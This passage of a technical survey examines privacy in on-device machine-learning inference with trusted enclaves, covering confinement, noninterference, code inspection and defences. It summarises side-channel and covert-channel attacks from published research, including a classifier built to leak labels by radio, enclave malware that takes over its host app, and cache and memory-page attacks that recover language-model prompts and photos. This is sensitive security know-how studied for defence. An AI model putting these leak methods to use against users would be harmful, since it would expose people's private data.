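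Their security proof relies on the subset sum problem, which is working out which numbers from a list add up to a given total. They chose 453 lists because the best known attack would then take about 2¹²⁸ steps. However, that estimate is for totals of about 453 bits, and a layer's input is a long list of numbers that are all masked with the same choice of subset. Every mask is a sum of lists chosen from the same 453. If the input has more than 453 numbers, every mask leaves some combinations of them unchanged, as with the stored masks above. Here the set of lists is public, so an adversary doesn't have to discover the pattern. A colour photo of 640 by 640 pixels has about 1.2 million numbers, so Carnival as described would not keep it private.

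### Origami and Amulet: less work for the enclave

Slalom moves data in and out of the enclave at every linear layer. Two later systems reduce this traffic. *Privacy-Preserving Inference in Machine Learning Services Using Trusted Execution Environments* (Narra, Lin and colleagues, 2019) presents Origami, which stops masking partway through the network. Amulet (Mao and colleagues) masks the weights as well as the data and lets the GPU run every layer.

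| System | What it masks | Guarantee for the input | Speed relative to the enclave alone | Time relative to an unprotected GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slalom | The input to every linear layer | Computational | 4 to 11 times as fast | About 10 times as long |
| Origami | The input to the early linear layers | One kind of attack failed in tests | 13 to 15 times as fast | About 8 times as long |
| Amulet | The weights, the input and the values between layers | None claimed | 8 to 9 times as fast | 2.8 to 4.8 times as long |

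The speeds come from different machines and networks, so small differences between the rows mean little. But Narra and colleagues compared Origami with Slalom on the same machine. For VGG-16, Slalom was 10 times as fast as the enclave and Origami was 12.7 times as fast.

Origami handles the early layers as Slalom does, then runs the rest on the GPU without masks. To find the earliest point at which dropping the masks seemed safe, Narra and colleagues trained a neural network at each candidate layer to reconstruct the original image from that layer's output. They allowed unlimited training examples in principle and used 50,000 images in practice. For VGG-16, they chose to mask the first four convolutional layers, after which the reconstructions no longer resembled the originals.

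A failed reconstruction is weak evidence that a layer's output hides the input. In one of Narra and colleagues' tests, the attack failed on the third layer's output but succeeded on the fourth's. The fourth layer computes its output only from the third layer's output, which must therefore have already contained the information the attack used. They responded by also testing the next two layers before choosing a cut-off, but a better attack might still succeed where theirs failed.

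Whoever controls the GPU also learns the label, because the GPU runs the final layers unmasked.

Amulet masks inputs and weights by multiplication. Suppose an input is 6 and a weight is 5. The enclave picks two secret numbers, 2 and 3. It multiplies the input by 2 to get 12, then divides the weight by 2 and multiplies it by 3 to get 7.5. The GPU calculates 12 × 7.5 = 90, and dividing by 3 gives 30, the correct product. Amulet does this with large random matrices, chosen so that each layer's masked weights cancel the mask on the previous layer's output. The enclave masks the weights once. For each query, it only has to mask the input, which also gets a fresh additive mask, and unmask the final result.

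The mask on the input is meant to protect the weights, because a user who could feed chosen numbers straight into the masked network might learn something about the weights. Amulet isn't designed to keep the photo private, but Mao and colleagues claim that the GPU's view has zero mutual information with the weights and with the values that enter each non-linear step. If the second claim were true, a version of Amulet that received photos directly from the camera might hide them perfectly from the GPU.

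Amulet's claim of perfect input privacy can't be exactly true for a network that uses ReLU. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the masking must leave each number's sign visible to the GPU. Amulet shuffles the numbers and multiplies them by positive random factors, neither of which changes the proportion that are negative. If that proportion is 40% for one photo and 45% for another, the GPU's views of the two photos differ, which perfect privacy rules out. The proof that the weights stay hidden relies on the same claim.

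## Whether the user can check that the program keeps the input

Masking a photo before it reaches the graphics processor does not keep it private if the program that adds the mask also sends the unmasked photo to the program's author. In arguing for perfect privacy, MLCapsule assumes that the program cannot do this and that the user can verify that it cannot. Preventing programs from leaking their input was a problem long before enclaves existed.

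### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on confidential data. The customer can stop the service from reading other files, but the service needs the data it works on and might pass that data to the service's owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem. He pointed out that a leak generally leaves no sign, whereas a customer who gets wrong answers at least has them as evidence.

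Some of the leaks he listed are obvious. The service might keep the data and return it when its owner next calls, save it in a file the owner can read, or send it to the owner in a message. It might also encode a few bits in the bill, which the owner has to see.

Other leaks use features that weren't designed for communication. Some systems don't let one program write to a file while another has it open for reading. A service with read-only access to a file can then signal a 1 by opening it and a 0 by closing it, while a program run by the service's owner repeatedly checks whether the file is free. The service can also vary its load on the machine so that another program can detect the slowdown. Lampson noted that this last channel is noisy, but that suitable codes can get a message through as long as the effect isn't zero.

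Confinement is certain if the service keeps nothing between calls and never calls another program. Lampson thought this impractical, because even reading a file involves the operating system. He proposed instead that the customer determine everything the service puts into the channels it has to use. The bill, for example, works like a purchase order: the customer calculates the price from a published specification, and the service can refuse the job. A prepaid package of ten skin checks follows the same principle, since its price can't depend on the photos.

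To prevent leaks through channels such as the load on the machine, the operating system has to make the service follow a pattern the customer has set, perhaps by slowing it down. If that is too inefficient, the customer can instead limit how many bits leak, but this gives up perfect privacy. Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

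### Noninterference

A program satisfies noninterference if what an adversary can observe doesn't depend on the secret. Suppose a deterministic program takes a photo x and other inputs u, such as the date and any messages from the provider. Let f(x, u) be everything the adversary can observe. Noninterference requires that f(x, u) = f(x′, u) for any two photos x and x′ and every u.

For a deterministic program, this is the same as perfect privacy. With u fixed, photo x produces the view f(x, u) with probability 1, so photos x and x′ have the same distribution of views exactly when f(x, u) = f(x′, u).

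Noninterference and perfect privacy differ when the program uses random numbers. In the one-pixel example, a key of 100 turns a brightness of 200 into 44 and a brightness of 10 into 110. If we treat the key as part of u, the output depends on the pixel and noninterference fails, although an adversary who doesn't know the key learns nothing. Requiring equal outputs for every value of the random numbers guarantees perfect privacy but also rejects some programs that have it.

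A user can't detect a violation from a single run, because the definition compares two runs. The user could process two photos and compare everything the app sends, but matching messages would prove little. The program might leak only photos of melanomas, or leak only after a certain date, and nobody can test every possible photo. To rule out such leaks, someone has to examine the program itself.

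### What reading the code can establish

A compiler translates source code into a binary, the file of instructions that the processor runs. Source code is much easier to read than a binary, but the provider could publish harmless source code and ship a binary built from something else. Reproducible builds let an auditor detect this. The provider publishes the source code along with the exact compiler and settings, so that anyone who compiles it gets the same file, bit for bit. The auditor can then compare the hash of that file with the hash of the program on the user's laptop.

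A faulty or malicious compiler could still put the same leak into both copies. *Moat* (Sinha, Rajamani and colleagues, 2015) removes the need to trust the compiler by analysing the binary directly.

Attestation doesn't replace inspecting the program. In MLCapsule, the provider uses attestation to check that its weights are going to the right enclave on the user's machine. The user can use the program's hash, which is part of the attestation, to confirm that the machine loaded the program they inspected. But the hash only identifies the program, so the user still has to read the program, or rely on someone who has, to find out whether it keeps the input.

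By default, the user can at least try. Intel's developer guide warns that anyone can disassemble an SGX enclave file, which means turning it back into readable instructions. Bauman, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *SgxElide*, treat this as a shortcoming and remove it as follows:

1. Before release, a tool overwrites the developer's own functions in the enclave file with zeros. It leaves only standard library functions and the code that will restore the rest.
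2. On the user's machine, the processor attests the blanked program to the developer's server.
3. The server sends the missing code over an encrypted connection, or sends the key to an encrypted copy on the user's disk.
4. The enclave copies the code over the zeros and runs it. It also seals a copy, so that it needn't contact the server next time.

In one test program, 170 of the 185 functions stayed visible, but the 15 that mattered were hidden. Hiding code from the user slows programs only slightly. Restoring the code took less than 5 milliseconds, and the programs ran less than 3% slower overall. *Pagoda*, which also loads encrypted programs into an enclave, reports an average slowdown of 2.1%.

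The attestation of such an enclave is genuine, but the hash covers a program with zeros where the developer's code will go. Bauman and colleagues acknowledge that an app store couldn't screen these programs, because an enclave could pass the scan and then unpack malicious code. They suggest restricting what enclaves can do and add that developers' signatures might help to identify culprits, but a signature helps only after someone has noticed the leak.

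*In Enclave Verification of Privacy Compliance* proposes checking proprietary programs against the data owner's privacy policy inside the enclave, without exposing the code. The owner then has to trust the checker instead of the program. A provider that uses MLCapsule may not need this check, because the design treats only the weights as secret. The provider could publish the enclave's code and still protect the weights.

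The user can't inspect the weights because they arrive encrypted. This matters less if the program performs the same operations in the same order for every photo and sends nothing out, because the weights then affect only the answer and the numbers inside the enclave. But if the model file also determines which operations run, a file the user can't read may cause a program they have inspected to leak information about the photo.

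### Four ways out of the skin app

Suppose that the skin company hides its enclave code and sells ten checks at a time. The user's laptop goes online only to buy more checks, install updates or send reports. The enclave could still get information out in several ways:

| Outlet | How the enclave could use it | Room for data |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data | It saves small copies of the photos in its sealed file and later encrypts them into a request for more checks | Each kilobyte holds a grey thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels |
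| Licence or update request | It replaces the random number in the request with encrypted results | A 16-byte number has 128 bits; ten labels with whole-percent scores take 95 |
| The result | It encodes something else about the photo in the last digits of the confidence score, which the app includes in a crash report | About 17 bits, for a 32-bit score above 50% |
| Running time | It takes a different time for each of the seven labels, and the app reports the times as usage statistics | 2.8 bits per photo |

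The enclave has to store the number of checks left, so it can't be memoryless as Lampson required. Without rollback protection, the user could erase anything the enclave had stored in the sealed file by copying the file before the first photo and restoring the copy before going online. The provider needs to prevent such rollbacks, and a hardware counter that blocks them also stops the user from erasing the stored data.

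The licence request contains a random number so that the user can't obtain extra checks by replaying an old reply. Encrypted results look just like a random number to anyone without the key, so the program could send them in its place without the user being able to tell. The user can't be allowed to choose the number, because they could pick one that an old reply already answers. The enclave could instead output the numbers for all its future requests before it sees the first photo, so that they can't depend on any photo.

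A user who controls the service app can more easily limit what the score and running time reveal, because the app can round the score to a whole percentage and leave running times out of its reports. A crash report that includes the result would still reveal the label.

### A network built to leak its answers by radio

Running time can also reveal the label to someone outside the device. In *An Electromagnetic Covert Channel based on Neural Network Architecture*, Gu, Chen and colleagues built a neural network designed to reveal the label this way. They tested it on two Nvidia edge computers, small machines that process data near the sensors that collect it.

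The hostile designer starts with an ordinary network that sorts images into ten classes. For each class, the designer makes a smaller copy by removing the parts that mostly output zero for that class, then retrains the copy to detect only that class, such as dogs. The finished model runs the ten small networks one after another and stops at the first match. If the dog network is sixth, a photo of a dog takes six steps, so the running time reveals the label.

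The eavesdropper measures this time by radio. A circuit that regulates the processor's power supply gives off a signal at about 1 MHz, which changes when the processor switches between idle and busy. With a loop antenna and a receiver that costs about $25, Gu and colleagues recovered every label in their tests from 25 cm away. The timing error was at most 11 milliseconds, smaller than the gap between neighbouring classes. Beyond 70 cm, they could no longer distinguish busy from idle.

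A customer would have little reason to suspect the model. The hostile network classified 81.93% of small colour photos correctly, compared with 82.61% for the ordinary one, and it took up 56 MB, compared with 241 MB. Every operation in it helps to classify the image. Gu and colleagues note that finding the channel by inspection takes expertise, and that the provider may have encrypted the model file to protect its intellectual property.

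The channel carries one of ten labels per classification, so each classification leaks at most 3.32 bits. Leaking a whole 1.2-megabyte photo would take about three million classifications, but a single one is enough to give an eavesdropper the diagnosis.

InferONNX accepts only a list of mathematical operations from the provider, but that restriction does not block this attack. To block it, the interpreter would also have to either reject models that can stop early or run every model to the end. A user can look for the pattern without opening the file by timing the app on photos from each class. A different time for each label would be a warning sign but not proof, because honest developers also use early stopping to save time.

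### Enclaves that attack their host

Sinha and colleagues explain that SGX stops an app from accessing the memory of an enclave it started, but lets the enclave access all of the app's memory. The enclave can't call the operating system directly, so it needs the app's help to open a file or send a message. Schlögl and Böhme argued that, because the user controls everything around the enclave, even a malicious one couldn't leak the input.

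Schwarz, Weiser and Gruss (2019), in *Practical Enclave Malware with Intel SGX*, built an enclave that takes over its host app. The enclave uses TSX, a feature of some Intel processors, to find out what is in the app's memory. It then writes to that memory so that the app runs pieces of existing code in an order set by the enclave. The attack gets past three common defences against such manipulation.

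The malicious enclave can then do whatever the app can do. Schwarz and colleagues warn that, on personal computers with poor isolation between apps, it could steal documents, encrypt them for ransom or send phishing emails in the user's name. They point out that Intel's threat model assumes enclaves are fully trusted.

The argument for MLCapsule is weaker if the provider hides its code, because a malicious enclave could make the service app send the user's photo. This could happen even if the user wrote the app and made sure that it sends nothing. Hidden code may also endanger the user's other files, which an honest service app would never touch.

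### Cutting the network and sandboxing the enclave

The simplest defence is to disconnect the laptop. Neither the enclave nor an app it has taken over can then send the provider anything over the internet. The protection ends when the laptop reconnects, unless the user has first erased every place where the program could have stored data. If the laptop never reconnects, the provider can't get the photo even if the code is malicious, provided nobody is listening nearby with an antenna, but the user can't buy more checks.

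A sandbox, a program that restricts what another program can do, allows the machine to stay online. *Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) describes a sandbox for servers that process confidential data. The provider's program runs inside the sandbox, which runs in an enclave. The user checks an attestation of the sandbox, so they can trust the sandbox without seeing the provider's program.

Before the program runs, the sandbox checks the program's instructions to make sure it can't reach outside its own memory. This would also block the attack by Schwarz and colleagues, which depends on writing to the host app's memory. The sandbox handles most of the program's requests for operating system services itself, because the program could otherwise encode data in the number or size of its requests. The size of the output depends only on the size of the input. The sandbox clears the program's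 memory after each input.

If the provider's program kept MLCapsule's counter, clearing the program's memory would delete it. A sandbox that both sides trust could keep the count instead, so the provider's program would not need to retain anything.

The case for Ryoan rests on this design rather than a formal proof, and Hunt and colleagues exclude several channels. A malicious program could leak information through its use of caches, memory pages or the wires to memory, or through the processor's performance counters. It could also vary its running time, though only once per request. If an observer can distinguish 1,000 different running times, the program can send about 10 bits per request, enough for a skin label and a score in whole percent.

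### What the machine-checked proofs cover

Sinha and colleagues' tool, Moat, checks one enclave program at a time for a form of noninterference. Someone first marks which data is secret. Moat models an attacker who can see and change all the memory outside the enclave between any two instructions. It uses an automated theorem prover to check whether anything that depends on a secret can reach that memory.

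One of Moat's examples is an enclave that generates one-time passwords for a bank. The enclave encrypts a secret and copies the result to ordinary memory, but it also reads the number of bytes to copy from ordinary memory. An attacker could increase that number and make the enclave copy out its encryption key as well. Moat detects the error, and replacing the variable with the correct length, 64 bytes, fixes it.

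Moat also flags the encrypted secret, because the ciphertext depends on the secret. Sinha and colleagues use another tool to show that the encryption protocol is safe, then mark this output as allowed. The combined guarantee is computational because it relies on the encryption.

The proof doesn't cover memory access patterns or timing. It assumes that the processor and the cryptographic library work correctly and that the program's code doesn't change while it runs, which excludes programs that use SgxElide. To check the skin app with Moat, someone would need access to the binary and would have to mark the photo as secret. The photo would also have to enter the enclave encrypted, because the proof assumes that an attacker can read everything in ordinary memory. Moat unrolls loops into separate steps, so a classifier with millions of multiplications would probably be much harder to check than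 a password generator.

*A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves* (Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues, 2017) studies the hardware platform instead of a particular program. It defines an idealised platform and proves that an attacker who controls the operating system learns nothing about an enclave beyond a stated set of observations. It also proves that models of two real designs, Intel SGX and MIT's Sanctum, behave like the idealised platform against certain attackers.

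For Sanctum, the proof by Subramanyan and colleagues covers an attacker who reads unprotected memory, watches shared caches and examines page tables, which map a program's addresses to physical memory. For SGX, it covers only an attacker who reads unprotected memory, because the hardware leaks information through shared caches and page tables. They model a single processor core, assume that the memory chips are trustworthy, and leave timing attacks for later extensions.

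The permitted observations always include whatever the enclave writes to ordinary memory. The theorem still holds if an enclave writes the photo there, because the platform has kept secret everything the program didn't reveal. The theorem can help against other observers, but the user still needs a check of the program itself.

*Cerisier* (Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues, 2026) proves properties of a whole system that combines a client, an enclave and arbitrary hostile code. In its simplest example, the enclave computes the number 42 and signs it. The client checks the signature and the enclave's identity before accepting the number. The client provably never accepts any other number, whatever the hostile code does.

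This guarantees that the result is correct, but not that the input stays confidential. An enclave could return the right label and still leak the photo. Rousseau and colleagues leave confidentiality, remote attestation, and input and output to future work, so their model has no network through which a photo could escape. They also mention VRASED, whose designers formally verified its hardware and software. Other researchers later found errors in that verification.

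## What other software on the machine can observe

Even if a classifier doesn't send the photo anywhere, it shares a processor and memory with every other program on the device. MLCapsule's argument for perfect privacy therefore also depends on none of those programs observing the computation. An ordinary app can't read the classifier's memory, and the operating system can't read an enclave's, but both can still observe some effects of the classifier's computation.

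A hostile operating system on a phone rarely needs such traces, since it can copy the photo as it leaves the camera. The traces matter more when the photo reaches the enclave by a protected route, as with VECODI's sensors, or when the enclave runs on somebody else's computer, as InferONNX allows. An app without camera access can't copy the photo this way and would have to rely on the traces, so apps are the more important threat for most people who run a model on their own device.

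### What an app can learn from a shared cache

A cache holds copies of data that the processor has used recently. Fetching data from main memory takes roughly ten times as long as reading it from the cache. One program can't read another's cached data, but it can time its own reads, and those times depend on what other programs have just used.

This is a particular problem for language models, because they begin by splitting the text into tokens and looking up each token's row of numbers in an embedding table. Suppose the table has four rows, for "mole", "itchy", "rash" and "fine", and the user types "itchy". The model reads the second row, which puts that row in the cache. Another app that can read the same table can now read the second row faster than the other three, which reveals what the user typed.

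The app can often read the same table because many programs that run language models map the model file into memory. If two programs map the same file, the operating system saves memory by giving them one physical copy. A freely available model isn't secret, so nobody has had much reason to stop other apps from opening the file.

*I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed how much text leaks this way. The adversary is an app without special privileges that the user installed for some other purpose. It can open the model file and run in the background while the user types, but it can't send requests to the model or tamper with it.

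The model's answer is easier to recover than the prompt. The model generates one token at a time and looks each one up in the table before generating the next, so the app sees the tokens in order and at regular intervals. The app misses some tokens and records some false ones. Gao and colleagues trained a language model to repair the text, using the regular timing to tell real tokens from false ones. The model looks up the prompt's tokens together, so the app sees them out of order. A second language model reordered them, using the recovered answer as a guide.

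Gao and colleagues tested five models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, on a desktop PC. The edit distance, which measures how many characters must change to correct the recovered text, averaged 5.2% for answers and 17.3% for prompts. Similarity in meaning, where 100% is a perfect match, was 98.7% for answers and 98.0% for prompts (the paper's abstract swaps these two figures).

Long prompts were harder to reconstruct because their tokens could be ordered in so many ways. For prompts of around 200 tokens, the edit distance rose to about two thirds, but the score for meaning stayed above 92%. The errors in wording therefore give little protection to someone who has asked about a symptom, because they wanted to hide the subject of the question.

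The attack worked on all ten programs tested when the model ran on the main processor. When a GPU did most of the computation, it still worked on the nine programs that left the table lookup to the main processor, but not on the tenth, which did the lookup on the GPU. The test machines were all Intel desktops, so these results don't show how well the attack would work on a phone.

The obvious defence is to give each program a private copy of the model, but this is only partial because some operating systems merge identical pages in memory. In llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models, Gao and colleagues found that private copies made loading 17% slower and took nearly 32% more memory when two or more copies of the model were running. They prefer to let only approved programs share the file, but current software lacks such a control. Some Intel processors, mostly for servers,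 can also reserve part of the cache for one program.

An enclave that decrypts its own copy of the weights, as MLCapsule's does, has no readable model file to share. Hiding the weights from the user would then also protect the user's text from other apps, at least against this version of the attack.

### Attacks that need no shared file

An app can also learn about another program's activity from a cache without sharing any data with that program. It fills part of the cache with its own data, waits, and checks whether any of it is missing. If so, another program has used that space. Suppose the row for "itchy" can only go in the left half of the cache and the row for "fine" only in the right half. An app that finds its data missing from the left half can rule out "fine". This method is less precise than timing a shared table, because many rows share the same part of a real cache.

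In *SLAC*, Xu, Roy and colleagues (2026) showed that a program without special privileges, running on the main processor of Apple's M1 chip, could follow the memory accesses of a language model running on the GPU through the cache that the two processors share. They first had to work out how the chip assigns memory addresses to parts of that cache, which Apple doesn't publish. The program recovered up to 94.8% of keywords in the prompts and up to 88.9% of the responses.

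These are the best results, not averages, and the two models, TinyLlama and GPT-2 Medium, are much smaller than those people now run on laptops. Even so, the attack gets around two of the defences above on this kind of chip. A private copy of the model doesn't help, because the attack needs no shared file. Moving the lookup to the GPU doesn't help either, though it stopped the attack by Gao and colleagues on machines where the GPU has a separate cache. Xu and colleagues call for the caches to be redesigned.

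A malicious classifier could also use the same cache to pass a user's inputs secretly to another app. Xu and colleagues used it as a covert channel and sent 62.5 kilobits per second, or 400 when the receiver could also use the GPU. At the slower rate, the classifier could send a 1.2-megabyte photo in under three minutes. A user who blocks the classifier's network access would therefore also have to monitor every other app that can go online.

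Models that process images also leak information through their running time. *Shape and Substance* (2026) studies vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on two kinds of machine. The software cuts each picture into a grid that depends on the picture's shape, so the preparation time revealed the aspect ratio on both machines. The number of cache misses (times when data wasn't in the cache) also revealed something about the picture's content, but this signal was weaker on the machine with the larger cache.

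Protecting the embedding table alone would not be enough for language models. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) reconstructs their answers from cache traces of the step that turns tokens back into text.

### What an operating system can learn from memory pages

An operating system manages memory in blocks called pages, usually of 4 kilobytes. It can't read an enclave's pages, but it controls which of them are available. When the enclave tries to use an unavailable page, the processor interrupts it and reports to the operating system which page is needed. A hostile operating system can therefore track the order in which the enclave uses its pages by making only a few available at a time.

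The ReLU step shows how this can reveal something about a photo. Suppose the program checks whether a number is negative and, if so, fetches a zero from page 7. The operating system observes a request for page 7 if the number is −3 but not if it is 5, which reveals the sign of one number inside the network. A single sign reveals very little about a photo, but the program repeats this step for every number in the layer.

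In *PRIVADO*, Grover, Tople and colleagues (2018) measured what the signs reveal together. They imagined a hospital that sends encrypted scans to a disease classifier in an SGX enclave, where the cloud company's operating system is the adversary. The adversary knows the network's layout and can send pictures to the classifier as an ordinary customer.

Grover and colleagues ran their own pictures through each network and recorded which branch the program took at each ReLU near the end, along with the label returned. They trained a simple classifier on up to 10,000 of these records to guess the labels of other people's encrypted pictures. It was right for 97% of handwritten digits from MNIST and 71% of small colour photos from CIFAR-10. Both collections have ten classes, so random guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The networks under attack were right 99% and 79% of the time, so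 the attack gave the operating system labels almost as accurate as the customer's.

The attack revealed the label but not the picture, and the networks were small even for 2018. Grover and colleagues call it a worst case because they assumed the adversary sees the complete trace of memory addresses. Still, if the ten classes are equally likely, an accuracy of 97% means the trace carries at least 3.0 of the label's 3.3 bits, and 71% means at least 1.5. Grover and colleagues list MLCapsule among the systems that leak inputs in this way.

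These traces are also a risk to the provider, because the user controls the operating system on their own laptop. Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, interrupted an SGX enclave after every instruction and recorded the pages it used. They recovered all the weights in the first layer of a small network, with an average error below 1% after about 20 queries for each weight. A customer with ten prepaid checks could learn little about the weights this way, so MLCapsule's counter gives the provider some protection.

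### Whether a neural network treats every input alike

*CIPHERSTEAL* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes neural networks as constant-time, meaning that they perform the same operations at the same memory addresses whatever the input. Grover and colleagues and Spielman and colleagues both found operations that depend on the input, which seems to contradict this description.

The disagreement is mostly about implementations. Grover and colleagues agree that multiplying by weights, which accounts for over 90% of the work in many networks, follows a fixed pattern. The remaining steps can be written in more than one way. For example, a program can compute ReLU by jumping to different instructions for positive and negative numbers, or by using a single instruction that returns the larger of two values. Both methods give the same result, but only with the first does the number's sign affect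 which memory pages the program accesses.

Spielman and colleagues looked for such traces in several widely used libraries. The table includes sigmoid and softmax, two other common nonlinear steps that both use the exponential function.

| Library | ReLU | Exponential | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Lite Micro in SGX, compiler optimisation off | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
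| The same, optimised for size | No leak found | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
| TensorFlow Lite | No leak found | Leaks | No leak found | No leak found |
| TensorFlow on an ordinary processor | No leak found | No leak found | No leak found | No leak found |
| PyTorch | No leak found | Not applicable | Leaks | Depends on the processor |

The first two rows come from the same source code, so a compiler setting alone can determine whether ReLU leaks. Someone who has read the source code, as MLCapsule's user may do, could therefore miss the problem. Spielman and colleagues add that the safe versions are safe by accident. The developers of those versions avoided branches because branches slow down instructions that process many numbers at once.

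The accidental safety of PyTorch's softmax is fragile. PyTorch uses a safe version if it detects that the processor supports the instructions it needs, and may use a leaky one otherwise. An SGX enclave typically gets this information through the operating system, which could falsely report that the instructions are unsupported and so make the program choose the leaky version.

Language models are different because, by design, the input determines which rows of the embedding table they read. Suppose each row has 4,096 numbers of two bytes each. A row then takes up 8 kilobytes, or two whole pages if it starts at a page boundary. An operating system that watches which pages an enclave accesses could recover the prompt token by token, without the noise that Gao and colleagues had to remove.

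### Data-oblivious programs

A data-oblivious program prevents leaks through addresses because its branches and memory addresses don't depend on secret data. To compute ReLU, the program loads both the number and zero into the processor and uses an instruction that keeps the larger. No page request or cached row depends on which one it keeps.

Grover and colleagues built a tool that makes this change automatically. It searches a neural network library for branches that depend on the input. In all the branches they examined, the program either assigns a value or does nothing, so the tool could replace each branch with an instruction that selects a value. The change slowed inference by about 1% on average. The whole system, including the enclave, was 17% slower on average than ordinary inference across 11 networks, largely because big networks didn't fit in SGX's memory. They then recorded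 the addresses for all the inputs in their test collections and found no differences.

If the addresses are the same for every input, they satisfy the definition of perfect privacy. But this guarantee covers only the addresses. Grover and colleagues left out timing, and Spielman and colleagues point out that some processors take longer to process certain numbers even when the instructions are identical.

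A data-oblivious lookup takes more work than a data-oblivious ReLU, because the program has to read every row of the table and keep only the one it needs. With 32,000 rows of 8 kilobytes, that is 262 megabytes per token. Generating a token with a model of seven billion two-byte weights already requires reading about 14 gigabytes, so the lookup would add about 2%. The delay could be more noticeable where a fast GPU runs the other layers and the main processor does the lookup. Reading every row would also defeat the attack by Gao and colleagues, because the time to read each row would no longer depend on what the user typed.

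In its documentation, Intel makes developers responsible for avoiding memory accesses that depend on secrets, and it doesn't guarantee that SGX will prevent such leaks. Recent Intel server processors have an optional feature called AEX-Notify that stops an operating system from interrupting an enclave after every instruction. Spielman and colleagues note that it doesn't hide page requests, so it would make their attack harder without removing the leak.

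### What encrypted memory reveals when it repeats

A TEE encrypts what the enclave writes to memory, but in many designs the same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. A counter that changed with every write would make each ciphertext different. Yuan and colleagues explain that designs that protect large memories, such as AMD SEV, Intel TDX, Arm CCA and the server version of SGX, leave counters out because they take up space. The desktop version of SGX, which MLCapsule used, protected a much smaller memory and had counters, but Intel has since discontinued SGX on desktop and laptop processors.

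Suppose a memory location holds a zero, which appears outside the enclave as the ciphertext K7. The enclave computes ReLU and writes the result there. If the input is −3, it writes another zero and the ciphertext stays K7, but if the input is 5, it writes 5 and the ciphertext changes to Q2. Someone who compares the ciphertexts from before and after the write learns whether the input was positive without decrypting anything.

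Data-oblivious code doesn't prevent this. In both cases the enclave executes the same instructions and writes once to the same address, so a cache or page trace shows no difference. But the ciphertext at that address still reveals whether the value has changed. Yuan and colleagues found this leak in programs produced by Glow, a compiler for neural networks, even though Glow's ReLU uses a single instruction and has no branch.

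The adversary in Yuan and colleagues' attack is the host machine's operating system or the software that manages its virtual machines. It can read the encrypted memory but can't decrypt it, and it has no access to the network's weights or structure. It can send its own pictures to the network and record whether each write changed the ciphertext. They trained a second neural network on these pictures and records to turn a record into a rough image. A third, trained on similar pictures, supplied realistic detail. The attack then searched for a realistic image that would lead to the same rough one.

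This method could produce a convincing chest X-ray that isn't from any real patient, so Yuan and colleagues judged the results on more than appearance. They checked whether the network gave the recovered image the same label as the original. They also checked whether the original was the closest match to the recovered image among 100 pictures of the same class, which would happen 1% of the time by chance. They tried more than 100 combinations of network, software and data, and report success rates above 90% in half of them.

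For chest X-rays, the adversary had only images of healthy patients to train on. Out of 14 possible diseases, 78% of the X-rays recovered from programs compiled with Glow got the same diagnosis as the original, compared with 69% for PyTorch. The original was the closest match to the recovered X-ray 67% of the time for Glow and 55% for PyTorch. For photos of faces, the original was the closest match 87% of the time for Glow and 70% for PyTorch, although the adversary had no other photos of those people.

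These figures are based on a very detailed record of the program's writes. Yuan and colleagues simulated this record by logging the writes directly, because the tool for observing individual writes on real AMD hardware didn't work with the current firmware. With a coarser tool that did run on the hardware, the closest match was right for 51% of faces, and for 26% of X-rays even though the adversary now had examples of half the diseases. The networks also differed between the two sets of tests, so the drop isn't due to the tool alone. Even the 26% rate is far above chance, so the inputs were still far from perfectly private.

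### Hiding the repetitions

The general defence is to make the ciphertext change each time a value is written, even if the value stays the same. *Cipherfix* (Wichelmann, Pätschke and colleagues, 2022) does this by adding a fresh random mask to secret data each time the program writes it to memory. The program stores the mask separately and removes it after reading the data back. In the ReLU example, it might write the zero as 113 the first time and as 42 the second, which gives different ciphertexts. This is blinding again, but the mask now hides the data from anyone watching the encrypted memory.

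The mask has to be wide enough that its values rarely repeat. An eight-bit mask has only 256 possible values, and Wichelmann and colleagues expect a repeat after about 16 writes. Their strongest version therefore masks several neighbouring bytes together, even if the program changes only one.

Cipherfix works on compiled programs, without their source code. It first traces where secret data goes so that it can leave public data unmasked. On average, the protected programs took 2.4 to 17.5 times as long to run, depending on the version of Cipherfix and how it generated the random masks. They ran slowest with the processor's built-in random number generator, which is designed for cryptography, and fastest with a simpler generator.

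Almost all the programs in these tests were cryptographic, so the figures are only a rough guide for a classifier. Leaving public data unmasked would probably save less in an image classifier, because nearly everything it writes between the first layer and the last depends on the photo. *CipherGuard* (2025) uses a compiler to address the same leak.

Yuan and colleagues doubt that repairs designed for cryptographic code will transfer directly to neural networks, and suggest alternatives with less overhead. A neural network tolerates small errors, so the program could add a little noise to each intermediate value before writing it to memory. It could also keep more values inside the processor, or combine neighbouring steps so that it writes less often. They haven't measured the overhead of these changes or their effect on the attack.

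They also suggest filling unused memory with random values instead of zeros, so that writing a zero no longer leaves the ciphertext unchanged. This would help with a single photo. But if the enclave uses the same addresses for the next photo, the adversary can compare the two photos' ciphertexts and see which values match.

### Two flaws that exposed the data itself

In the attacks above, software infers the data from a pattern, but hardware flaws have also let it read the data directly. The best-known example for enclaves is Foreshadow, which Jo Van Bulck and colleagues published in 2018. It led Hanzlik and colleagues to warn against the SGX chips of the time. Processors save time by starting instructions before they have checked whether the program is allowed to run them, and discard the results if it isn't. On the affected Intel chips, such an instruction could briefly use an enclave's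 unencrypted data and leave a trace of it in the cache.

An attacker could read a photo in the enclave this way, however carefully the developer had written the classifier. The researchers also extracted the key that the processor uses to sign attestations, and a user with that key could obtain the provider's weights. An affected chip was therefore less secure than the transparent enclave that Pass and colleagues studied, which keeps its signing key secret. Intel released updates that clear the relevant cache when an enclave stops running, and fixed the flaw in later chips. A provider can refuse to send its weights to a machine whose attestation shows that it lacks the updates.

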